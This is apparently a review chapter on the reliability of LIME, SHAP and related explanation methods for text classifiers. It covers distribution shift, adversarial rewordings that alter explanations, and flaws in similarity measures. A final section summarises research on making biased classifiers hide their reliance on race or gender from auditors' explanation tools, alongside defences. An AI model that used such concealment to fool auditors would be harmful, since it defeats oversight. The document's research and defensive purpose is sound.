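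In one example, two features are perfectly correlated in the original data. The classifier uses only the second, but the explanation mentions only the first. The explanation predicts every output correctly, so it appears perfect. If the features become independent in new data, the explanation starts to fail, although neither it nor the classifier has changed. Two words that always occur together in the training texts could cause the same error.

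Their method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), looks for the explanation *E* whose worst match with the classifier *B* is as good as possible:

$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\delta(x)}\bigl[\ell(E(x), B(x))\bigr]$$

Here *p*<sub>δ</sub> is the original data shifted by *δ*, and ℓ measures the disagreement between explanation and classifier. The maximum is an explanation's disagreement under the worst shift in Δ, a set of small changes to a few features. The minimum is taken over explanations, so the solution is the explanation with the smallest worst-case disagreement.

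This is too hard to compute directly, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which every case may have its own worst shift:

$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\bigl(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Each training step for a linear explanation uses the gradient to estimate which shift would most increase the error for a case, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error under that shift.

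Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on bail records from two states, school records from two districts and patient records from two counties. They built explanations of a five-layer neural network on data from one state, district or county and applied them to the other. For LIME and SHAP, they selected representative cases and explained each new case with the linear model from the nearest one. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same label as the network.

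| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |

LIME lost 15% to 19% of its fidelity and SHAP 12% to 18%. ROPE with several models lost 1% to 7% and was also the most accurate of the four on the new data. The version with a single model lost only 0% to 3% but was still less accurate than LIME or SHAP on the new bail records, so a small loss does not by itself show that an explanation is accurate. The table also lacks a counterpart to the random baseline, such as an explanation that always gives the network's more common answer. Because each network chooses between two labels, that explanation would agree with it at least half the time.

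In another experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the correlations, means or variances of the features in artificial data. Changes in correlations hurt LIME and SHAP badly, while changes in means or variances hurt them less. ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10% when the correlations changed. However, the labels were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn and may not behave like a useful classifier.

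The losses apply to users who keep old explanations, such as an audit report listing the words a classifier relied on last year. These results don't measure what happens when someone runs LIME on a new document. ROPE's small changes to a few features also poorly represent a new text domain, which introduces words with no coefficient in the old explanation.

Updating the classifier also makes old explanations less accurate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied card-fraud detection, again with tabular data, using isolation forests (which flag unusual transactions) and ExIFFI, an explanation method designed for them. Ozechi replaced the five top-scored features with typical values and measured how much the fraud score changed. For an unchanged detector, this effect shrank by 9.1% over four successive periods. When Ozechi applied the old detector's explanations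 to updated detectors, they had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones, with no sign that the gap was widening. Ozechi concludes that performance figures do not reveal a loss of faithfulness, but performance and faithfulness fell together in this experiment, so FactCheck is better evidence for that conclusion.

### Whether explanations reveal that a classifier is failing

An explanation might still be useful under distribution shift if it showed which predictions to distrust. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested this with LIME and SHAP on text. They applied RoBERTa models trained on one dataset to new ones, and trained a simpler model (a random forest) to predict whether each answer was right.

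The random forest can't use the scores of individual words directly, since most words occur too rarely. Ye and Durrett therefore added up the scores by type of word and position:

$$F(v) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{token } i \text{ has property } v} \phi_i$$

A property *v* might be "proper noun in the question". If a question names a person and the model gave that name little weight, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. The random forest learned such patterns from 500 labelled examples in the new dataset. The table shows how often the random forest correctly predicted whether the original model was right.

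| New data | Model's own confidence | Confidence and text features | Same, plus LIME | Same, plus SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 62.6% | 63.6% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| TriviaQA | 67.0% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| HotpotQA | 63.1% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| MRPC | 57.0% | 71.8% | 73.6% | 73.5% |

The second column includes the same word types and positions but no explanation scores, so comparing the last two columns shows what the scores added. They helped on every dataset, but the gain was large only on SQuAD-Adversarial. Each passage in that dataset has a misleading sentence added at the end, and the scores can show that the model relied on the wrong words. On the other four datasets, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.8 points. QNLI and MRPC are the two sentence-pair classification tasks, so they are the closest to the classifiers discussed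 here.

LIME did slightly better than SHAP throughout. Ye and Durrett suggest that this is because SHAP gives a lot of weight to artificial texts with only a few words left, which rarely mean anything.

The warning signs did not always carry over to another domain. A random forest trained on TriviaQA was useful on HotpotQA, and vice versa, but one trained on SQuAD-Adversarial did worse on both than the model's own confidence. People with 500 labelled examples and access to the model's parameters could instead continue training the model. On QNLI and MRPC, this brought accuracy to about 80%, higher than with the explanations.

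Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, note that adding up scores by word type discards the words' meanings. They also gave the random forest a numerical summary of the top-scored words' embeddings. They trained the question-answering model on slightly altered questions written by large language models, which improved both its answers in new domains and the prediction of its errors. The models whose errors were easier to predict also concentrated their importance scores on fewer tokens. Scores that help predict errors may not be faithful, however, because a random forest can exploit any regular difference between the scores for right and wrong answers, including one caused by the explanation method's own errors.

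More often, people look at explanations after they know a classifier has failed. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa to detect AI-written text and tested them on short local news articles. A RoBERTa detector trained on one collection caught nearly all the AI-written articles but also flagged 43% of the human-written ones. Another RoBERTa detector, trained on a more varied collection, flagged only 0.08% of the human-written articles but caught just 48% of the AI-written ones.

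Morloher and colleagues then applied SHAP's Partition explainer to 50 correctly detected texts, to AI-written texts that the detector had missed, and to Wikipedia articles that it had wrongly flagged. They infer from the scores that detectors respond to the calls to action typical of chatbots and miss texts with invented names and details. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three analyses tests whether the scores are faithful. The researchers attribute the Wikipedia errors to low "burstiness", meaning that formal prose varies little in its wording and structure. Word scores cannot show this, because burstiness is a property of the whole text and SHAP only divides the prediction among its tokens.

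Correct labels are often unavailable once a classifier is in use, so some researchers look for ways to detect problems without them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distribution of attribution scores on new data with the distribution on earlier data, and treats a clear difference as a sign of a problem. In tests on tabular data, including census records in which a new ethnic group appeared, LIME and SHAP detected shifts about equally well. LIME was much slower, and its instability can cause false alarms and missed shifts.

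For a fixed classifier, such an alarm can respond only to changes in the documents, so it misses a pure concept shift, in which only the correct labels change. It could also have gone off needlessly in the fact-checking data, where words such as "video" and "social" moved to the top while the classifier remained as accurate as before.

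## How small rewordings change an explanation

An adversarial rewording keeps the predicted label but changes which words rank highest in the explanation. A dishonest writer could use one to hide what the classifier relied on. Researchers also use these rewordings to stress-test explanations. Their programs search for the rewording that changes the explanation most, so an ordinary edit may have a much smaller effect.

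### The search and its constraints

XAIFooler, the rewording algorithm that Burger and colleagues built to test LIME, treats the task as an optimisation problem. For a document *x* with explanation *e*(*x*), it looks for the rewording *x′* whose explanation is least similar:

$$\min_{x'}\; \text{Sim}\bigl(e(x),\, e(x')\bigr)$$

subject to four conditions:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad \text{Meaning}(x,x') \ge \delta, \qquad \text{edits} \le \varepsilon\,|x|, \qquad \text{top}_k(e(x)) \subseteq e(x')$$

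Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted label, "Meaning" is a computed similarity between the two texts, and *ε* is the share of words that the search may replace. The last condition requires the *k* highest-ranked words to still appear somewhere in the new explanation, so the search can't succeed just by replacing them.

The first condition keeps only the label the same, so the probability may still change. If a rewording lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.57, local accuracy requires SHAP's scores to fall by a total of 0.41, even if the explanation method works perfectly. The second condition relies on a program to check that the meaning is preserved. If that check is too lenient, the search returns texts with different meanings, and their explanations ought to differ.

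### ExplainFooler

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier search, ExplainFooler, and tested it on LIME and integrated gradients. ExplainFooler deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction changes, then edits the text, starting with the most influential word. For each word, it tries up to 50 replacements taken from embeddings that place synonyms close together. It discards candidates that change the label or the part of speech, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. The search stops once it has replaced half the words.

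ExplainFooler measures change in one of two ways. The first is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores. The second compares their "location of mass", the average position of the scores in the text:

$$\text{LOM} = \frac{\sum_t t\, \phi_t}{\sum_t \phi_t}$$

Here *φ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score of the word at position *t*, counting from 0. For "not bad", the location is 0 when the scores are 0.3 and 0, and 0.67 when they are 0.1 and 0.2. The measure becomes erratic when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero.

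The table shows the rank correlation between LIME explanations of AGNews articles before and after rewording. "Search" means the search guided by Euclidean distance, and "random" a random choice among the candidates.

| Words replaced | DistilBERT, search | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, search | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
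| 20% to 30% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The explanations change a lot, but the search accounts for little of the change. Random replacements changed DistilBERT's explanations almost as much, and in two rows they changed RoBERTa's more. The search had a clearer advantage on film-review sentences. With up to 10% of the words replaced, the correlation for DistilBERT was 0.64 under the search and 0.79 under random replacement. However, the paper prints the same figures for a second measure, the overlap between the top halves of the two lists, so at least one of those tables must be wrong. Training on attacked texts is one possible defence. On AGNews, a BERT classifier trained this way had more stable explanations than DistilBERT under one version of the search and less stable ones under the other.

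Burger and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that Sinha and colleagues used only 500 artificial texts, which makes the sampling noise about three times as large as at LIME's default setting. Sinha and colleagues did not report how similar two explanations of an unchanged article are, so noise could explain much of why the correlation after random edits was only 0.71.

The second objection is that ExplainFooler edits the most influential words first, which naturally changes the explanation. It compares scores by position, so if it replaces "tedious" with "exasperating", it compares the scores of those two words rather than counting "tedious" as missing. But the new word is in the most influential position, and there may be good reason for its score to differ. In one of the paper's examples, which used integrated gradients, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating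 flick". The label stayed negative, but the classifier's confidence fell from 98% to 57%.

### How XAIFooler responds

XAIFooler draws three to nine times as many artificial texts as ExplainFooler, depending on the dataset. Burger and colleagues stopped there because drawing more made the explanations little more stable. The search does not replace the top *k* words (*k* is 5, 3 and 2 for the three datasets) or very common words such as "the". It works through the rest in order of their influence on the prediction and accepts a replacement only if the RBO between the old and new explanations falls.

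The number of permitted edits is unclear. The paper's main text gives a limit of 10% of the words, with at least three edits always allowed, but its appendix gives 20%. For a film review of 230 tokens, the limit would be 23 edits at 10% and 46 at 20%. In a gender-bias text of 11 tokens, three edits replace more than a quarter of the text.

Burger and colleagues compared XAIFooler with random edits and with repeated LIME runs on unchanged texts. The table gives their results for DistilBERT. Rank change is the total number of places the top words moved.

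| Dataset | Top words counted | Kept, noise only | Kept, random edits | Kept, XAIFooler | Rank change, noise only | Rank change, random edits | Rank change, XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% | 4.92 | 5.90 | 10.43 |
| Symptom to diagnosis | 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% | 1.30 | 1.72 | 3.95 |
| Gender bias | 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% | 0.53 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

On film reviews, sampling noise alone removes an average of 0.85 words from the top five, and the attack removes 1.25. The attack thus removes an extra 0.4 words per review, or one word in every two or three reviews. The attack looks stronger when measured by rank change, which more than doubles. The two measures differ because a word that leaves the top five counts as one loss whether it falls to sixth place or sixtieth, and the lower-ranked words in a long review change places easily.

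Random edits changed the top five words of film reviews no more than noise did, but on the gender-bias texts they removed almost as many top words as XAIFooler did. In a text of 11 tokens, a random edit often changes one of the top two words itself, which XAIFooler avoids.

### Separating the attack from the noise

XAIFooler generates a LIME explanation for each candidate rewording and keeps the one whose explanation is least similar to the original text's. If LIME samples new artificial texts for each explanation, some candidates will look effective only because of sampling noise.

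Suppose that rerunning LIME on an unchanged review keeps all five top words 25% of the time, loses one 65% of the time and loses two 10% of the time. The average share kept is then 83%, as in the table. Someone who ran LIME 20 times on each review and reported the worst run would show two lost words for 88% of reviews, without editing any of them. A fair test would either explain the final rewording again with new artificial texts or run LIME on the unchanged text as many times as the attack did, but Burger and colleagues report neither.

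When XAIFooler finds no acceptable edit, it returns the original explanation, which counts as 100% kept, so there is also a bias in the other direction. This may explain why, on film reviews with DistilBERT, 89% of the top five words survived a version of the attack guided by the location of mass, more than the 83% that survived noise alone. The difference between 83% and 75% is therefore only a rough estimate of what rewording adds.

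The explanation of an individual text can change much more than the average. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash that "gets" worse in winter, a need to moisturise "regularly", and joint pain. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The word "joint" fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. Noise alone moves the top three words of such texts by a total of one to three places on average, so a fall of eight places is unlikely to be noise, although the search did select this case. Both edits are harmless, but a doctor who read only the top few words would no longer see the joint pain. The model predicted peptic ulcers, which is a strange diagnosis for these symptoms, so it is doubtful that the original explanation described sensible reasoning either.

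In another example, from a hate-speech dataset, XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and that word rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. It rose because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so after the edit one score covered both occurrences. The new explanation may describe the edited tweet correctly. The experiment shows only that the explanation changed, so it doesn't establish Burger and colleagues' conclusion that the attack can make a system give correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

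An attacker would need repeated access to the classifier's probabilities. On the two shorter datasets, the search took three to nine minutes per text on one graphics card.

### How the similarity measure decides the success rate

Because RBO doesn't account for word meaning, replacing any word outside the protected top few lowers the measured similarity of the two lists, even if the replacement is a perfect synonym with the same score.

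Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They ran the attack on DistilBERT with each of nine measures, in batches of 50 texts, and counted it as successful if similarity fell below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. They left out film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days of computing. In 2025, Burger and colleagues rescored the successful rewordings with measures that allow for synonyms. The table gives the results for symptom descriptions at the 50% threshold.

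| Measure that guided the attack | Words changed in successful attacks | Success rate | Success rate after allowing for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 17% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (how far each word moved) | 14% | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 4% | 100% | 96% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 5% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.7 | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 19% | 8% | 0% |

LIME almost always fails the test when judged by Jaccard similarity but usually passes when judged by RBO with *p* = 0.5. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of 50% means that a third of the words in each list are missing from the other. The attack changed only 17% of the words, so some of the mismatch probably came from unedited words that entered or left the list. Burger, Walter and Le warn that LIME's own variation can be enough to make it fail the test under Jaccard similarity.

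To allow for synonyms, the 2025 study pairs each replaced word *a* with its replacement *M*(*a*) and gives the pair partial credit between 0 and 1:

$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \text{Syn}(a, M(a))}{|A \cup B|}$$

An unchanged word gets full credit, and a replaced word gets credit equal to the cosine similarity between its embedding and its replacement's. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a rash who feels "really sick" and "worried" in the original text, and "real sickly" and "alarmed" in the rewording.

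| Rank | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The two lists share four words and contain ten distinct words in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.40. Partial credit for the three replaced words raises it to 0.64, which implies an average credit of about 0.8 per word. Even three perfect synonyms would raise it only to 0.70, because the denominator still counts each pair as two words. Burger therefore also proposes subtracting the number of pairs from the denominator, which would raise the similarity to 1 in that case.

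The fall from 98% to 8% probably overstates how harmless the attack is. Each search stopped soon after it crossed the threshold. At the 60% threshold, for example, successful Jaccard attacks on symptom texts ended at an average similarity of 56%, so a little credit for synonyms is enough to raise such a text back above the threshold. The searches also were not designed to defeat the new measure. An attacker who knew about it would look for different edits, so 8% is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of the risk.

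Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of synonymy, since they can rate related words as similar even when the meanings differ. Burger repeated the analysis with a second kind of embedding and with a thesaurus, where a word pair gets either full credit or none, and reports that the main findings held.

### What the 24% measures

The result for RBO with *p* = 0.5 did not change because this measure depends mostly on the first word. If the top word keeps its place, every depth has an overlap of at least one word, and for long lists

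$$\text{RBO} \ge 0.5\left(1 + \frac{0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5^2}{3} + \dots\right) \approx 0.69$$

If the top word loses first place, the overlap at depth one is zero and RBO can't exceed 0.5. No pair of long lists can score between 0.5 and 0.69. The 50% and 60% thresholds therefore capture practically the same event. The success rates are identical at both thresholds, at 24% for symptom texts and 40% for gender-bias texts.

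In about a quarter of the symptom descriptions, the search found a rewording that removed the top word from first place. Replacing the top word with a synonym doesn't explain this, because the search wasn't supposed to edit that word. Sampling noise may have contributed to the changes in rank where the first two words had similar scores. With 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. For a reader who looks mainly at the top word, this is the most useful result in the table.

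The row for "Kendall's tau" has a different problem. Kendall's measure normally counts the pairs of words that two lists place in opposite order. The formula in the paper instead counts the positions at which the lists have different words:

$$\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\bigl[A_i \ne B_i\bigr]$$

The two explanations of the rash have a different word at every position, so this formula gives them a similarity of 0. The four words they share form six pairs, and only one pair ("rash" and "body") changes order, so a true Kendall measure restricted to the shared words would give 0.83. Moving one word from the bottom of a list to the top shifts all the others, which removes every match. The paper attributes the success rate of nearly 100% to the sensitivity of Kendall's tau, but it tested a different and much stricter measure.

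### Whether the edits preserve meaning

One of the symptom descriptions comes from a patient with headaches who has had little success with over-the-counter pain relievers. The table shows how the search changed the description at each threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Words replaced | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | "over-the-counter agony relievers" |
| 50% | 2 | "they don't seem to assistance much" |
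| 40% | 4 | "I have strived taking" |
| 30% | 7 | "I have been assuming headaches" |

No patient would write "agony relievers", but the phrase is understandable, and only this first version could pass as the same text with slightly odd wording. The second edit breaks the grammar, and the last one changes the facts, since assuming a headache is different from having one. A changed explanation for the last version is little evidence about stability, because testing stability requires that nothing relevant has changed.

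In this example, "headaches" ranked first throughout, with a score between 2.8 and 3.1, while no other word in the top six scored above 0.4. The search reached its thresholds by changing the ranks of words that had little influence.

The programs that check for meaning miss such problems because they select replacements by embedding distance and part of speech, so "pain" and "agony" count as interchangeable nouns. Burger and colleagues also compared whole texts using a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a single embedding. XAIFooler's rewordings scored 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was more sensitive, rising from 33 to 67 for film reviews and from 12 to 47 for symptom descriptions with DistilBERT. None of these checks involved human readers.

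*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes TextExplanationFooler, an attack that exploits the same weakness. In one news item, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The researchers tested it against two gradient methods and attention weights on five datasets, but did not test LIME or SHAP.

Fewer edits would make the rewordings more convincing. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, argue that researchers should fix the amount of change in the explanation and look for the smallest number of edits that produces it. An explanation method that needs only one edit to change that much is then less stable than one that needs five. The usual search is bad at finding the smallest number because it accepts the first edit that helps at all and builds on it.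 Burger and Walter instead propose a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of rewordings, combines and mutates them, and selects the best.

In one example, a dog owner writes "i play tennis". Replacing "play" with "toy" moves "tennis" from seventh place to first in the explanation and lowers its rank-biased overlap (RBO, *p* = 0.5) with the original explanation to 28.9%. A different rewording needed four replacements to reach 26.5%. The single edit changes only one word, but "i toy tennis" is not grammatical English. The two explanations still have a Jaccard similarity of 78%, because seven of the nine distinct words across them appear in both.

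### Paraphrases and SHAP

These attacks all targeted LIME or methods based on gradients and attention. SHAP's scores can change too, because they also depend on how the classifier responds to fragments of the text. If someone rewrites "not bad" as "not poor" and the classifier scores "poor" alone differently from "bad" alone, the ranking of "not" and the word after it can reverse, even though the classifier's score for the whole text stays the same and both explanations are correct.

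Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, studied SHAP on reworded film reviews. Their Explanation Stability Score takes pairs of different texts with the same label and averages the cosine similarity of their SHAP scores:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\bigl(\phi(x_1^{(i)}),\, \phi(x_2^{(i)})\bigr)$$

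A score of 1 means that all texts with the same label have proportional explanations, and 0 means that their explanations have nothing in common on average. The researchers computed the score for the original texts and again after randomly replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Each word had a 20% chance of being replaced, and the replacements were not designed as attacks. The table shows the results for test texts.

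| Classifier | Film-review sentences, original → paraphrased | Full film reviews, original → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 → 0.095 | 0.149 → 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 → 0.179 | 0.189 → 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 → 0.005 | 0.012 → 0.010 |

The score fell in every case, by 10% to 14% for BERT and RoBERTa and by more for DistilBERT. Sakib and colleagues interpret this as a loss of stability, but the score never compares a text with its paraphrase. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every SHAP value in every text, each explanation would become its opposite, yet the score would stay the same. The score can also fall when each explanation has changed only slightly.

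Even the original scores are hard to interpret. Two reviews can praise a film in different words and at different points in the text, so their explanations need not match token by token. The paper doesn't explain how it aligns texts of different lengths. If it aligns them by position, the score compares the third token of one review with the third token of another.

Sampling noise is also a concern because the researchers allowed only 100 calls to the classifier per text. Yang and colleagues' KernelSHAP runs on customer reviews barely agreed even with 200 artificial texts. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that noise from the explanation method affects their score. Masking the five highest-ranked tokens lowered BERT's confidence by only about 0.02 on the test sentences and RoBERTa's by less than 0.003, which makes it doubtful that SHAP had found the words that mattered. A more direct test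 would compare the cosine similarity between the explanations of each text and its paraphrase with the similarity between two runs on the unchanged text.

### Whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault

When a rewording changes the explanation, the classifier may be relying on different words, or the explanation method may have reacted to a change that didn't affect the classifier. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to separate these causes in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and Sample Shapley, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, on BERT and two older kinds of network, using four text datasets.

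In one condition, Tang and colleagues added random noise to the word embeddings, so the disturbance passed through the classifier before it reached the explanation method. In the other, they left the input alone and added noise to the output probabilities, which bypasses the classifier. They chose noise levels that reduced accuracy about equally in both conditions. As the embedding noise grew, the word rankings became less similar to the originals. The output noise did not change the rankings, even at the highest level. Tang and colleagues conclude that the classifier is the more likely source of fragile explanations.

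The result for output noise may follow from the arithmetic alone. The paper gives each label *k* a noise term *ε*<sub>*k*</sub> and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde{P}_k(z) = \frac{P_k(z) + \varepsilon_k}{\sum_i \bigl(P_i(z) + \varepsilon_i\bigr)} = \frac{P_k(z) + \varepsilon_k}{1 + \sum_i \varepsilon_i}$$

As written, the noise depends on the label but not on the artificial text *z*, so every artificial text's probability is shifted by the same amount and divided by the same number. The shift only changes the surrogate model's constant term. The division scales all word scores equally, so their ranking can't change as long as the divisor is positive.

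For instance, noise of 0.2 on the positive label and 0.05 on the negative label changes the four scores in the original "not bad" example from 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.56, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.80. The Shapley value of "not" falls from 0.3 to 0.24, which is 0.3 divided by 1.25, and the value of "bad" stays at 0. Any method whose scores are linear in the classifier's outputs would pass this test, even if it was unstable in other ways.

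If Tang and colleagues instead drew new noise for every artificial text, the rankings should have changed a great deal. Their highest noise level has a standard deviation of 1, and they used 200 artificial texts. By the formula for LIME's standard error, this would add an error of about 0.17 to every word score, more than most words contribute to a prediction. The rankings were perfectly stable, which fits a single shared draw much better.

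Their second argument concerns the *condition number* of LIME's regression, which measures how strongly errors in the classifier's outputs can affect the word scores. In simulations with 200 artificial texts, it was below 7 for texts of 20 words and mostly below 13 for texts of up to 40. They regard values below 30 as safe. For *m* artificial texts and *d* words, a rough estimate is

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\sqrt{md}}{\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{d}}$$

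This gives 6.5 for 20 words and 11 for 40, close to the simulations. For a film review with 140 distinct words, it gives about 70. The reassuring result therefore applies to short texts but not to the film reviews in the same study, unless LIME draws many more artificial texts.

Repeated runs on unchanged texts already show that the explanation method is responsible for part of the variation. To find out how much a rewording adds, researchers could explain both versions many times. Let *ē*(*x*) be the average explanation of a text and *V*(*x*) the variance of a single run around it. If the runs are independent and each replaced word is matched with its replacement, then

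$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{e}(x') - \bar{e}(x) \rVert^2 + V(x) + V(x')$$

The last two terms are sampling noise. The first comes from the classifier, though perhaps only from its odd responses to fragments.

In the tennis example, a large share of the change in the explanation probably came from the classifier. The score of "tennis" rose from 0.04 to 3.04 after the edit, while the scores of "dogs" and "balls", the two highest-ranked words in the original explanation, moved by only 0.08 and 0.12. Sampling noise is unlikely to have changed one word's score so much more than the other two. The classifier seems to have treated "tennis" very differently once "play" was gone, and if so, the change in LIME's explanation was accurate.

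## Concealed classifier behaviour and defences against manipulation

An attacker can manipulate an explanation by rewording the document, but the owner of a classifier can also manipulate it by changing the classifier. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that the owner of a classifier that decides purely by race or gender can make its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. This matters most to auditors and regulators, who may only be able to examine a classifier by querying it.

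The evidence comes from tabular data on 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. No published study appears to have reproduced the finding for LIME or SHAP on a text classifier. Concealment would probably work on text too, because the artificial texts that LIME and SHAP generate differ so clearly from real ones, but nobody knows how well.

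The nearest evidence from text concerns explanation methods other than LIME and SHAP. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) showed that gradient-based explanations of BERT classifiers can be made misleading with almost no change to the predictions. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) produced text models whose attention weights hid the models' reliance on gender and misled people in a study.

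### More realistic samples for LIME

On tabular data, LIME creates artificial cases by adding random noise to the case it explains, and many of them look nothing like real data. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua and colleagues, 2020) replaces the noise with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates artificial cases and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The generator receives the categorical values of the case, such as race or gender, so that its samples stay close to that case. An optional filter discards samples that the second network rates as unrealistic. LIME then fits its surrogate model as usual.

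Saito and colleagues tested the sampler on the same three datasets, against classifiers that conceal their use of a sensitive feature. They measured how often that feature appeared among the explanation's top *k* features. One attacker knew only ordinary LIME, and the other had full access to the new sampler. The values in the column for random rankings follow from the number of features, which is 9 for COMPAS and German credit and 100 for the communities data.

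| Dataset and cut-off | Random ranking | Ordinary LIME | New sampler, uninformed → informed opponent | Sampler and filter, uninformed → informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, top 1 | 11% | 0% | 99.7% → 82.7% | 99.9% → 84.3% |
| German credit, top 1 | 11% | 0% | 61.2% → 16.8% | 60.8% → 28.8% |
| German credit, top 5 | 56% | 65.6% | 61.6% → 56.8% | 67.6% → 65.0% |
| Communities, top 1 | 1% | 0% | 2.2% → 0.6% | 7.0% → 6.2% |
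| Communities, top 10 | 10% | 9.2% | 31.3% → 10.8% | 84.0% → 83.2% |

The sampler works very well on COMPAS, even against an informed opponent. On German credit, the informed opponent removes most of the gain for the top feature, and no version does much better than chance for the top five. On the communities data, the sampler needs the filter to withstand the informed opponent, who otherwise pushes the sensitive feature back to where a random ranking would put it.

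The new sampler did little harm to ordinary explanations. Saito and colleagues checked how often the classifier gave the same label to other cases that shared the features named in the explanation. The rate rose from 71.5% to 73.3% on COMPAS and from 74.6% to 77.9% on German credit, and fell from 82.9% to 80.6% on the communities data. The main drawback is that the auditor needs enough real data to train a generator for each new domain.

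This network generates table rows, so it can't be used on text. Its closest counterparts for text are the versions of LIME that fill gaps with a language model's suggestions. Pham et al. and Mihaila et al. tested those versions on ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show whether fluent samples would expose a concealed bias.

### Checking the answers to explanation queries

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, try to detect concealment. Their auditor sees only the classifier's labels, without probabilities, and doesn't know what kind of classifier it is. The auditor collects realistic reference cases and asks the classifier to label them. For every later query, the method finds the 15 most similar reference cases and checks whether their labels fit the query's label:

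$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

Here *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance from the query to the farthest of these neighbours with the same label, and *d*<sub>other</sub> is the distance to the farthest with a different label. If *d*<sub>same</sub> is 1 and *d*<sub>other</sub> is 3, the score is 0.75. If the classifier had given the query the opposite label, the score would be 0.25. If none of the neighbours has a particular label, the distance for that label is treated as infinite, so the score is 1 if all 15 share the query's label and 0 if none does.

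The auditor then compares the scores of real cases with those of the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates. Carmichael and Scheirer do this with the areas under the two cumulative distributions. For scores between 0 and 1, such an area equals 1 minus the mean, so the comparison comes down to

$$\Delta = \text{mean score of real cases} - \text{mean score of artificial cases}$$
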